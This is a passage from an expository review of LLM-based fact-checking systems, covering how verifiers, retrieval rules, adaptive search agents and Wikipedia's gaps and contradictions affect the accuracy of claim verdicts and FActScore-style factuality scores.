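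The same strictness appears outside Wikipedia. *Peerify* (2026), a test of systems that check reviewers' claims about scientific papers, includes a manual analysis of 150 errors. In 83 (55%), the verifier had the right passage but did not label the claim supported because one detail, such as an exact count, wasn't repeated word for word. In another 54 (36%), the search had missed the supporting passage. A better search would not fix the 83 strictness errors, and a stricter prompt would cause more of them.

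### When the program overrides its verifier

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the sentence saying that the holiday's purpose is to honour those contributions. The verifier marked this sentence as refuting the claim and concluded in its written explanation that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" in the separate verdict field. The program found no supporting passage for this verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

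In this case, the verifier interpreted the evidence correctly but then filled in the wrong label. Measures of retrieval and accuracy would not show this, because they would only record that retrieval succeeded and the final label was wrong.

The program overrides verdicts under four rules, and always replaces them with "not enough information":

- *Stance:* at least one passage must point the same way as the verdict, and the verifier must have given that assessment a confidence of 0.6 or higher.
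- *Coverage:* for a verdict of "supported", the verifier must report that the evidence covers everything in the claim.
- *Conflict:* if passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict requires passages on both sides.
- *Attribution:* if the claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced", the model must confirm in a separate call that the passages establish who made the statement and when.

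The table shows what the rules did to the 293 verdicts. The coverage rule never applied.

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Attribution | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The rules raised the number of correct verdicts by one on the Wikipedia claims but lowered it from 71 to 65 on AVeriTeC. The attribution rule caused most of the damage. Certain words trigger it regardless of how the claim uses them. It applied to a claim about whether a first coronavirus case "had been declared" in Milwaukee County by a certain date, and to a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", because "states" can also be a verb. Neither claim is about what someone said, but the rule overturned a correct refutation of each.

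The stance rule has a different weakness. In two cases, two passages together supported the claim, and the verifier correctly answered "supported" but marked each passage as partial support. The rule rejected the verdict because neither passage was enough by itself. It could also reject a correct verdict on the claim that the Rodney King riots began in the most populous county, even if the search found both pages and the verifier combined them correctly.

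For five claims, including the one about Labor Day, the verdict contradicted the verifier's own explanation. In all five, the program could have reached the correct answer by using the verifier's assessments of the passages instead of its verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues recommend recording the verdict before and after the rules apply. Without that record, the AVeriTeC results would have made the verifier seem too cautious, when part of the caution came from the program. The researchers don't recommend removing the rules, because a reader can do little with a verdict that isn't tied to a passage.

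### The same passages, ten verifiers

Pavlíček and colleagues also gave ten verifiers identical passages for all 293 claims, using an earlier prompt and no attribution rule. Of these claims, 215 were labelled "supported" or "refuted". The table gives results for six of the verifiers, including how many of the 215 ended as "not enough information" and how the rules changed the total number of correct verdicts.

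| Verifier | FEVER (%) | FEVER 2.0 (%) | AVeriTeC (%) | Ended as "not enough information" | Effect of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80.0 | 74.2 | 72.0 | 17 | +4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 84.0 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 28 | −3 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 85.0 | 78.5 | 60.0 | 43 | −2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 79.6 | 60.0 | 50 | −6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 81.0 | 72.0 | 54.0 | 75 | −15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 72.0 | 60.2 | 53.0 | 82 | 0 |

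Of the ten verifiers, the small Qwen model from the main experiment left the fewest claims unsettled, so the caution described above isn't peculiar to it or to small models. In total, 476 verdicts on these claims ended as "not enough information", and 391 of those came directly from the verifiers. The rules removed 57 correct verdicts and corrected 22 wrong ones. The harm they did depended on how reliably a verifier filled in the fields they inspect. Muse Glimmer often answered "supported" while reporting that the evidence covered too little of the claim, and the coverage rule overturned 15 of its verdicts.

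The Labor Day error also recurred. In 27 cases across eight of the ten verifiers, the verdict contradicted every passage the verifier had assessed with confidence. In 19 of these cases, the passage assessments pointed to the correct label.

The undecided verdicts were concentrated on certain claims. All ten verifiers decided 76 of the 215 claims, while at least seven left another 26 undecided. These 26 may be hard to judge, or their passages may not have contained enough evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't trace the evidence in this part of the study, so the counts don't show that the verifiers were wrong to leave them undecided.

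### The same claims against all of Wikipedia

The small collections made searching artificially easy. Accuracy fell when the researchers switched to the full collections. On the Wikipedia datasets, the loss was on claims labelled "not enough information" and came to 19 points on FEVER and 17 on FEVER 2.0.

The search returned complete evidence for 109 of the 128 supported and refuted Wikipedia claims, down from 127, but accuracy on those claims hardly changed.

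| Claims | Correct with the small collection | Correct with all of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, supported or refuted (66) | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, not enough information (34) | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0, supported or refuted (62) | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0, not enough information (31) | 25 | 8 |

Wikipedia may contain other sentences that settle the 18 claims whose recorded evidence no longer reached the verifier, or the verifier may have relied on partial evidence, its memory or the claims' wording. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

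The small collections made the claims labelled "not enough information" easy, because for 39 of the 65 they contained no passage about the subject. The verifier got only one of those 39 wrong. The other 26 were variants of claims with recorded evidence, so the collections contained related sentences, and the verifier got 15 of them wrong. The full copy of Wikipedia has related pages for nearly any subject. With it, the verifier got 51 of the 65 wrong, answering "supported" or "refuted" for 48 of them.

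Like the placeholders in the experiments described earlier, the small collections therefore mostly tested whether the verifier could detect a lack of evidence, not whether it could reject related evidence that neither supports nor refutes the claim.

The fall in accuracy therefore probably comes mostly from judgement, although it looks like a search problem. The search found relevant pages, and the verifier treated them as proof. Some of the 48 verdicts may have been correct, though, because FEVER's annotators sometimes missed evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the passages justified these verdicts.

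The search was a more obvious problem on AVeriTeC, where accuracy fell from 65% with the annotators' own answers to 36% with passages retrieved from the full collections of archived web pages. The search returned passages from every cited page for only six claims. Part of the loss may also come from the text itself, because archived pages are harder to interpret than an annotator's summary, which may already state the conclusion.

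Usmanova and colleagues concluded instead that retrieval is the main bottleneck, after comparing retrieved evidence with the annotators' evidence on four datasets. Two Llama models were 14 to 22 points more accurate with the annotators' evidence. The largest gains were on Climate-FEVER, whose evidence comes from Wikipedia. For example, checking the claim that the Arctic is warming twice as fast as the global average required two passages, but the search returned only one.

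Their test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it changes two things at once. Using the annotators' evidence adds passages that the search missed, but it also removes irrelevant passages that a good verifier would have ignored. Their own results show how much irrelevant passages can reduce accuracy. On ClimateCheck, a set of social-media claims about climate change, both Llama models were more accurate with no evidence than with retrieved evidence, by 19 and 24 points. A better search would help with both problems, but so would a verifier that recognised when its passages didn't settle the claim.

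### Does it help to search again?

Adaptive search lets a language model decide whether to search again and what to look for. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with four such procedures, all using the same 9-billion-parameter model:

- *A sufficiency check.* The model reads the retrieved passages and decides whether they are enough. If not, it names the missing fact and writes another query, for up to three rounds of searching.
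- *A question list.* The model writes up to three questions about the claim, searches for each, and then writes a follow-up query for each one still open.
- *A chain of questions.* The model puts the answer to one question into the next, as the claim about the most populous county requires. Each answer must come with a quotation from a source.
- *A tool-using agent.* The model chooses its own actions, such as which kind of search to run and which passages to open, and can run up to six searches per claim.

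The small collections held almost no further evidence for another search to find, so finding more evidence could not improve the results. The chain of questions scored 14 to 23 points lower than a single search. It required eight to ten calls to the model per claim, and each plan, answer and quotation had to be in a valid format. If any of these steps broke down, the program counted the claim as a failure, even when the verifier still gave a verdict. The result is a reason to be cautious about using a small model for a long procedure, but it doesn't show that chained questions can't work.

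The full collections were a better test because the single search had missed evidence that was there. The researchers ran the other three procedures on them and reran the single search.

| Procedure | Model calls per claim | FEVER (%) | FEVER 2.0 (%) | AVeriTeC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | about 1 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 |
| The same single search, repeated | about 1 | 66.0 | 51.6 | 38.0 |
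| Sufficiency check | 2.3 to 2.7 | 65.0 | 55.9 | 34.0 |
| Question list | about 4.6 | 63.0 | 57.0 | 37.0 |
| Tool-using agent | 7.7 to 10.9 | 66.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 |

On the two Wikipedia datasets, the agent scored the same as a repeat run of the single search. Its apparent gain on one dataset and loss on the other are therefore no larger than the difference between two runs of the same program. Between those two runs, 32 of the 293 verdicts changed, even though the verifier received the same input for all but one claim.

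The extra searches also found little of the missing evidence. The sufficiency check delivered complete evidence for one more Wikipedia claim than the single search did, and the question list did so for three more. The agent delivered it for 85 claims, down from 109, partly because it left out evidence it had already found. It stopped in 71 of its 293 investigations because it was repeating an action, and it reached its step limit in another 103.

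The researchers then tested the agent on 714 Wikipedia claims they hadn't used before. It was right on 54.2% of them, compared with 55.7% for a single search, and needed almost nine model calls per claim. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 2.1. The agent again delivered complete evidence for fewer claims, 233 compared with 309, but it correctly judged more of the 238 claims labelled "not enough information", 90 compared with 67. This may be only because a verifier with less evidence is more likely to choose that label.

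For Wikipedia claims like these, the larger test is good evidence that this agent doesn't help much with this model. The evidence against a substantial benefit from the other procedures is weaker. In the main experiment, the server kept reloading the model, which may have made its answers less consistent. When the researchers reran the full-collection tests without the reloads, the sufficiency check corrected seven verdicts and made one wrong, for a gain of one to four points. If the check made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

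The study has other limits. A larger model might plan its searches better. The comparison used about a hundred claims per dataset, so it could miss a gain of several points. The researchers had also used all 293 claims while developing the system, which could have affected any procedure's accuracy.

### Where more searching has helped

Other studies suggest that the benefit depends on the claims. Pavlíček and colleagues cite work by Tian and colleagues, in which an agent that searched the web improved verdicts on political claims but not on claims from FEVER. Usmanova and colleagues let a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, decide when to search again. Its accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6% on 63 AVeriTeC claims, a gain of six claims, but didn't improve on ClimateCheck. On both datasets, it was still far less accurate than when it was given the annotators' evidence.

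Multi-hop claims should benefit most, since their evidence is often on a page that a first search can't identify. *Reasoning Paths as Signals* (2025) compares verifiers that connect evidence from several pages with verifiers that don't. The advantage was small on FEVER, where most claims need only one sentence. On HoVer, one of the multi-page systems led an ordinary verifier by about five points on claims that needed two, three or four steps. The comparison covers both how the systems find evidence and how they combine it, so the lead can't be attributed to search alone.

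Training a model to search may also work better than prompting it to. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that could search up to three times per claim, rewarding it for correct labels and correct evidence. The share of FEVER claims for which the model gave both the right label and exactly the right evidence rose from 19.0% to 49.1%.

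Most of that gain came from the model no longer citing irrelevant sentences. When extra sentences are ignored, the share of claims with the right label and all the recorded evidence rose only from 47.2% to 55.9%. Both the trained and untrained models could search three times, so the comparison shows the value of training rather than of extra searches.

Sometimes searching adds little because the model's training already covers the answer. *FIRE* (2024) describes a system that either gives a verdict or searches again after each step. With GPT-4o, its F1 at identifying false claims on one test set was 0.68 with search and 0.57 without. On two other sets, it scored slightly higher without search (0.65 versus 0.63, and 0.71 versus 0.68).

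### Found but not opened

Counting evidence as found once it appears in the search results can hide a failure to read it. A search tool usually returns a list of titles, addresses and short extracts, and the model has to open a page to get its full text. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) studies whether models do this, using questions about 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club or a company's quarterly revenue.

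In one case in August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Luna searched once, received 18 results and opened none of them, then cited an old article on PayPal's own site. With its usual web search, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of cases.

To compare models fairly, Walters and colleagues gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same ten search results for each fact, always including a page with the current answer. Models opened no page in anywhere from 2.6% of cases (gpt-oss-120b) to 76.0% (Qwen3-8B). Across all the models, 6.4% of answers based only on the search extracts were out of date, compared with 1.3% of those that cited an opened page. For the open models' answers about sports, the figures were 20.2% and 2.1%.

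These differences don't prove that opening a page prevents errors, because models may open pages more often for some questions than for others. In a separate, more direct experiment, the researchers gave three models 50 outdated claims about which club a player belonged to. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the player's Wikipedia page among the search results, it accepted 14 of the 50 claims, all without opening a page. It accepted none when the prompt contained the page. For gpt-oss-20b, the number of accepted claims fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

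If a pipeline passes retrieved text straight to the verifier, the verifier can't fail to open a page. Qwen3-8B's remaining errors can still occur, because it made them when it already had the page. To investigate such errors, the researchers examined the model's internal calculations with methods that estimate which words each layer favours. Their prompts stated a player's old club as fact and included a Wikipedia page that gave the new one. Even when Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the page had influenced its calculations. The new club ranked above the old one partway through the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few.

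That analysis covers only football and other sports transfers, and the researchers didn't alter the calculations to test what caused the reversal. But the prompt is arranged like an ordinary fact check, in which the verifier receives a false statement and the evidence against it.

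## What happens when Wikipedia is silent, wrong or out of date?

A program can find the best sentences in Wikipedia, interpret them correctly and still give a wrong verdict, because the fault is in Wikipedia itself. Four faults of this kind need separate treatment:

- *A missing fact.* Hibo Wardere published a memoir about her campaign against female genital mutilation. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, the paper that introduced FActScore, found the book on Google Books but not in Wikipedia.
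- *An error.* According to one Wikipedia sentence, the film *Kick* brought Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for new directors. He won one, and the news article cited for the sentence doesn't support more.
- *An inconsistency.* Pakistan's economy is both the 41st and the 42nd largest in the world in FEVER's copy of Wikipedia.
- *An old copy.* Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss as head of PayPal in March 2026. A copy of Wikipedia from January 2026 would presumably support the claim that Chriss runs the company and refute the claim that Lores does.

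When a checker finds no support for a claim, the fact may still be on a Wikipedia page it didn't search. FActScore, for example, retrieves passages only from the page about the person in question. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marks this claim as unsupported because Flaherty's page doesn't name the director, although the film's page does.

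### How silence becomes a verdict

Checkers that merge "refuted" and "not enough information" treat a claim that Wikipedia doesn't cover the same as one it contradicts. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) instructs a fact-checking model to answer "unsupported" if Wikipedia contradicts the claim or if the model cannot find supporting evidence.

FActScore's human annotators worked under the same rule. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts the annotators had marked unsupported, all from biographies written by PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web.

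| Reason for the label | Facts (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A Wikipedia sentence contradicts the fact | 13 |
| The page doesn't mention the fact | 7 |
| The statement is subjective | 5 |
| The annotators made a mistake | 3 |
| The statement is irrelevant to the person | 1 |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 |

Fewer than half of these facts contradict a particular sentence. For the seven in the second row (23%), the annotators read the whole page and concluded that the fact would appear there if it were true. Two of the seven are that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* and that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has donated money to charities.

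The same reasoning is much stronger for the film than for the donations. Suppose that a claim has a probability p of being true before anyone opens the page, and that the page would mention a true claim of this kind with probability m. If the page never mentions false claims, the probability that an unmentioned claim is true is

p(1 − m) / (1 − pm)

In this example, each claim has a 70% chance of being true before we check the page (p = 0.7). If a page lists 95% of an actor's films, a film missing from the list has only a 10% chance of being a real credit. If a page mentions 5% of an actor's gifts to charity, a missing gift still has a 69% chance of being real, so its absence is almost no evidence against the claim. These numbers are invented, but they show that what we can infer from a missing fact depends on how complete the page is for that kind of fact.

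A checker can therefore reasonably reject a role missing from a full filmography, but not a minor donation missing from a biography. In Faye's case, Min and colleagues also noted that the page on *Cleopatra* doesn't mention her, which strengthens the inference. FEVER's annotators were stricter and did not count a list of films as refuting a claim about a film not on it. PerplexityAI may also have taken the claim about donations from a web page outside Wikipedia.

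Even careful readers can wrongly conclude that Wikipedia lacks a fact because one page omits it, as two of Min and colleagues' examples show. Annotators rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* because his own page doesn't mention it, but the newspaper's page lists him among its staff. In a separate comparison of annotators' labels, two people disagreed on whether the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed. The answer was in a table on the England cricket team's page.

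An automatic checker has even less reason to draw conclusions from missing evidence. FActScore's verifier receives five passages of at most 256 tokens each, which may be a small part of a long page. When Min and colleagues examined 30 errors by their ChatGPT-based verifier, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence in 21 cases. The verifier misjudged the right passage in only one. Settling the claim often required reading the entire page, for example to establish that an actor did not appear in a film.

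### How much does Wikipedia leave out?

Min and colleagues estimated the effect of facts missing from Wikipedia by searching elsewhere on the web for 30 unsupported claims from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people. They found support for three and concluded that Wikipedia covers most of the important information about people. But with a sample of 30, the true share of unsupported claims with support elsewhere could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

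Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found a larger gap. They checked biographies written by versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against web search results, then rechecked the claims against each subject's Wikipedia article. Passages from the article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. For models that wrote long answers, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points, and the ranking of the models changed.

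The two findings are closer than they look because their percentages are based on different totals. In Amatya and colleagues' test, web results supported about 35% of the original Llama model's claims. If the article supports two fifths of those, about 21% of all claims have support on the web but not in the article. That is roughly a quarter of the claims the article doesn't support, near the top of the range for Min and colleagues' estimate. Some of these facts may still be in Wikipedia, on another page or in a part of the article that the search didn't return.

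Wikipedia has no page on many subjects. Saeed and Razniewski report that 43% of the subjects gpt-5-mini wrote about are not in Wikipedia. Using selected web sources instead, they could verify 57.6% of the claims about such subjects. But they warn that some of the model's subjects may not exist. Wikipedia is right to have no page on a subject the model invented, such as a fictitious town.

Thorne and colleagues also limited FEVER's evidence to the introductions of Wikipedia pages, so the dataset lacks facts that appear only further down an article.

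### Rare subjects and other languages

*The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of Wikipedia pages changes a score. Its dataset, RiDiC, contains 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models, grouped by page views into popular, middling and rare. GPT-5 and two small models, Llama and Qwen, wrote about each subject. A modified version of FActScore then checked the same answers against three collections of evidence: the subject's own page, that page plus the top ten results of a Wikipedia search, and, for rare subjects only, the subject's page plus other pages that link to it.

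GPT-5 wrote in one answer that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rain, local flooding and gusty winds but never became a hurricane. With the storm's own page as evidence, the checker accepted only the claim about winds. The other three claims sound true, but they failed because of which pages the checker could use. It accepted the rain and flooding once it had the search results, and the claim that the storm never became a hurricane once it had the linked pages.

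Across the dataset, however, adding pages often lowered the scores. The table shows the percentage of claims that the checker accepted in English.

| Subjects | GPT-5, own page | GPT-5, search added | Llama, own page | Llama, search added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular rivers | 74 | 66 | 58 | 55 |
| Popular disasters | 88 | 76 | 72 | 70 |
| Popular cars | 77 | 67 | 53 | 52 |
| Rare rivers | 50 | 53 | 25 | 29 |
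| Rare disasters | 63 | 62 | 43 | 48 |
| Rare cars | 63 | 59 | 32 | 35 |

For rare subjects, replacing the search results with linked pages changed Llama's scores by at most one point and lowered GPT-5's by one to four.

The verifier receives only the five best-ranked paragraphs. When pages are added to the collection, any support already there remains, but a paragraph from another page can push one from the subject's own page out of the top five. This ranking fault probably explains the drop for popular subjects, because their own pages are long and already contain most of what the models wrote.

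The gains for rare subjects are harder to interpret. Some come from facts that the subject's own short page leaves out, as with Edouard. Others may come from pages about a different subject with the same name. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and 3,293 river names in the collection behind RiDiC are not unique, so a search can return a page about the wrong river that seems to support the claim. Linked pages mostly avoid this problem because each link leads to one particular page. Braslavski and colleagues had no human labels for these answers, so we can't tell which score is most accurate.

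Their figures also understate how often Wikipedia has little information. Of the 426,449 rivers in Wikidata, 40,914 have an English Wikipedia page, and 17,783 have one that editors haven't marked as a stub, an article too short to be complete. Braslavski and colleagues left out stubs and very short pages because there would have been nothing to check claims against.

All the scores were lower in Chinese than in English. With only the subject's own page, the checker accepted 38% of GPT-5's claims about rivers (55% in English), 40% about disasters (66%) and 42% about cars (67%). Adding search results reduced the Chinese figures to 20%, 18% and 30%. Scores fell sharply even for rare subjects, although a wider search had sometimes raised them in English. GPT-5's score for rare rivers fell from 35% to 15% with search results and to 27% with linked pages.

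GPT-5's lower score in Chinese is not a reliable measure of how many more mistakes it makes, because Chinese Wikipedia has less material, with only 2,984 river pages that aren't stubs, and the checker is harsher in Chinese. When Braslavski and colleagues translated FActScore's claims and evidence into Chinese, the checker accepted 53.9% of the claims, while human annotators had accepted 61.7%. The translation may have introduced some errors, but the model being graded could not have caused this gap, since its claims were the same. The further drop after adding search results suggests that ranking works worse in Chinese, as the researchers also suspect.

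### Wikipedia first, then the web

To cover gaps in Wikipedia, BAFE, a checker by Zhao and colleagues, searches the web, but only for claims that a Wikipedia page doesn't support. It first splits an answer into atomic claims and compares each with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support a claim, a language model rewrites the claim so that it makes sense on its own and writes one Google query. A model then judges the claim from the titles and short extracts of the top five results. A claim that fails both checks counts as an error.

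Zhao and colleagues tested BAFE on 786 claims from 18 biographies. Three annotators with full internet access judged each claim, and their majority vote counted as the correct answer. The researchers also ran FActScore and the Google-based SAFE on the same claims.

| Checker | Minutes per biography | Cost per biography (US cents) | Agreement with annotators (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAFE | 7.2 | 6.7 | 89.3 |
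| SAFE | 28.7 | 49.3 | 84.5 |
| FActScore | 0.7 | 2.1 | 70.0 |

BAFE agreed with the annotators most often and cost about a seventh as much as SAFE. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of BAFE's lead to Wikipedia. SAFE rejected the claim that Antonio Gasalla has appeared in numerous plays after receiving disconnected extracts that mentioned his films and television work. Several paragraphs on his Wikipedia page support the claim.

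FActScore's low agreement with the annotators is partly due to a difference in sources. The annotators could use any reliable source, while FActScore checks whether one Wikipedia page supports a claim, so it can be right about that page and still disagree with them.

Some of the evidence BAFE finds on the web is also in Wikipedia. In another example, a biography mentions that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. BAFE's Google search returned several pages that support this, including the film's Wikipedia page. This second step found evidence that the narrow first search had missed, and a search of all of Wikipedia would have found it too. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many of the claims supported only in the second step were missing from Wikipedia altogether.

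The design also favours accepting claims. BAFE never rechecks a claim that Wikipedia supports, so it accepts claims that repeat Wikipedia's errors. It rechecks all other claims on the web, including those that Wikipedia contradicts. If a biography gives a wrong birth date and some website repeats it, BAFE can accept the date even though Wikipedia has the correct one. Sending only unmentioned claims to the web would avoid this, but the first step would then have to distinguish claims that Wikipedia contradicts from claims it doesn't mention.

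### When two pages disagree

Wikipedia sometimes contradicts itself, but most checkers assume it is consistent and treat one good piece of evidence as enough to settle a claim. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) took 700 atomic facts at random from a November 2024 copy of English Wikipedia and used CLAIRE, a language-model program, to search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample.

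The 3.3% rate is a minimum, because CLAIRE can miss contradictions and people reviewed only the facts it flagged. Even at that rate, errors can affect a single biography, which can contain 30 claims. If Wikipedia states all 30 and they are typical of its facts, another sentence in the encyclopedia will contradict about one of them.

In a larger collection of confirmed contradictions, 55% concerned numbers, and 23% involved numbers, often years, that differed by only one. Pakistan's two rankings are of this type. Semnani and colleagues name outdated information as one cause of such conflicts. Economic rankings change from year to year, so an editor may have updated one page and not the other. Even a fresh copy of Wikipedia can therefore contain old facts.

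Contradictions also affect the datasets that researchers use to grade checkers. In FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that includes tables as evidence, Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of "supported" claims could have been labelled "refuted" if the annotators had used another Wikipedia page. One of these claims is about François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A Wikipedia table of the dukes dates the creation of the title to 1492. A program that finds the sentence about 1515 will accept the claim, while one that finds the table may reject it, and either verdict would fit the evidence the program found.

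One remedy is to keep searching after finding the first piece of evidence, but this produces false alarms. Of the 44 facts CLAIRE flagged, 21 were not confirmed as contradictions. Its typical mistakes include confusing people who share a name, treating a rounded number as a different one, and comparing facts from different periods. CLAIRE works better as an aid for people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with their usual tools.

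### Does Wikipedia support its own sentences?

Under Wikipedia's rules, articles should rest on published sources, so another way to judge a Wikipedia sentence is to check it against its source. Walden, Ricci and colleagues did this for 1,485 biographies in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025). They split the articles into claims and had GPT-4o-mini look for up to three sentences of evidence for each. It searched the rest of the article for claims in the introduction, and the cited sources that anyone can open online for claims in the body. It then rated the support from −1 (fully refuted) to 1 (fully supported), and the researchers counted 0 or below as unsupported.

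By this measure, the body of the article did not support 19.3% of the claims in introductions, and the accessible sources did not support 26.5% of the claims in the body. The researchers could not trace 82% of the claims in introductions to an outside source, because the supporting sentences in the body had no citations.

Few of these claims are likely to be false. Many introductions give a date or place of birth that appears nowhere else in the article. The study left out the many citations that lead to printed books or articles behind a paywall. It also looked for a citation on each sentence, while editors often put one at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it. The labels come from a language model, though in a pilot test on 160 claims it agreed with the human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The figures measure how much a reader or a program could confirm from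 the citations, which is less than how much is true.

Even when supporting evidence exists, it can be hard to find. Walden and colleagues searched for it with BM25, the word-matching formula, then had Rank1, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, reorder the top ten sentences. The table shows the percentage of evidence sentences that appeared in the top five.

| Evidence needed | Introduction claims, BM25 | Introduction claims, reordered | Body claims, BM25 | Body claims, reordered |
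|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 86.6 | 90.7 | 85.7 | 90.7 |
| Two sentences | 47.3 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 75.4 |
| Three sentences | 27.4 | 35.3 | 48.3 | 58.6 |

These searches each covered only one article or one cited source, so they were much easier than a search of all of Wikipedia. When a claim needed several sentences, those sentences were far apart, on average about 9 sentences in the cited sources and 15 in the articles. A passage would often have to be very long to contain them all.

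Walden and colleagues' results matter most for checkers built on FEVER, because all of FEVER's evidence comes from article introductions. A program that accepts a claim because of an introductory sentence usually has no citation to follow. To reach a source, it would first have to find the sentence in the body that supports the introduction. That sentence may not have a citation, and if it does, the source may be behind a paywall.

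To check only whether a model's answer agrees with Wikipedia, a clear Wikipedia sentence can be the final evidence, and no further checks are needed. To check whether the answer is true, it is better to treat the sentence as a strong lead. For most claims in a long biography, the effort of confirming it would outweigh the harm of an occasional error. For a claim with serious consequences, a checker should at least look for a conflicting page, note the date of the copy and open the cited source. In the Duke of Châtellerault example, searching Wikipedia further only reveals the conflict, and resolving it requires an outside source.

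## How far can the resulting factuality scores be trusted?

Researchers usually combine the verdicts on single claims into one score for a language model. In FActScore, a widely used version, the score of one answer is

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ I[C supports a]

Here y is the answer, A is its list of atomic claims, |A| is the number of claims, and C is the knowledge source. The sum adds 1 for each claim a that the source supports and 0 for any other. The model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it doesn't decline to answer.

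A model's score is the average of the scores for its individual answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Suppose Wikipedia supports 20 of the 40 claims in one biography and 9 of the 10 in another. The model's score is the average of 50% and 90%, or 70%, although Wikipedia supports only 29 of the 50 claims, or 58%.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold fairly well there. When two annotators checked the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which system had written the biographies. About 70% of the disagreements were over debatable claims, such as whether Chadwick Boseman, who produced one music video, was a producer. The assumption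 that all claims matter equally is harder to defend. In one biography of Ylona Garcia, the claim that she appeared in *ASAP* and the claim that *ASAP* is a television show add the same amount to the score.

In the original study, freelance fact-checkers examined biographies of 183 people written by three systems from early 2023. The last row of the table is a rough calculation from the published shares.

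| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts declined (%) | 0.5 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore (%) | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| FActScore without irrelevant claims (%) | 49 | 65 | 85 |

An irrelevant claim is about something other than the prompt's subject or builds on an earlier false claim. For example, a prompt about John Estes produced a description of the actor William Estes. The published figures are consistent only if irrelevant claims count as unsupported, which lowers PerplexityAI's score by about 14 points and the other two systems' scores by 6 or 7.

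The scores also depend on who is in the sample. ChatGPT's fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

### Estimating the score automatically

Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues built an automatic estimator. One language model splits the biography into claims. A second receives each claim with five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and the question "True or False?"

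An optional second test hides each word of the claim in turn and uses retrieved text to estimate how likely that word is to appear there. The claim passes if the average probability is high enough, and the combined method accepts only claims that pass both tests. This corrects some errors. For example, one model accepted the unsupported claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, but the second test rejected it based on a passage that describes him as a Canadian architect.

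The table compares the estimates with the human scores. "Llama" is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions.

| How the score was obtained | InstructGPT (%) | ChatGPT (%) | PerplexityAI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama with passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| Llama with passages and second test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
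| ChatGPT with passages and second test | 37.3 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| ChatGPT without passages | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Random verdicts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

With the best version for each system, the estimate is within 2 points of the human score, but the best version differs between systems. Llama's estimate using passages alone was nearly exact for PerplexityAI but 17 points too high for ChatGPT. Adding the second test made the estimate nearly exact for ChatGPT but 10 points too low for PerplexityAI. Someone testing a new model has no human score to help choose a version, so the expected error is larger than 2 points. Min and colleagues recommend running both of their best versions.

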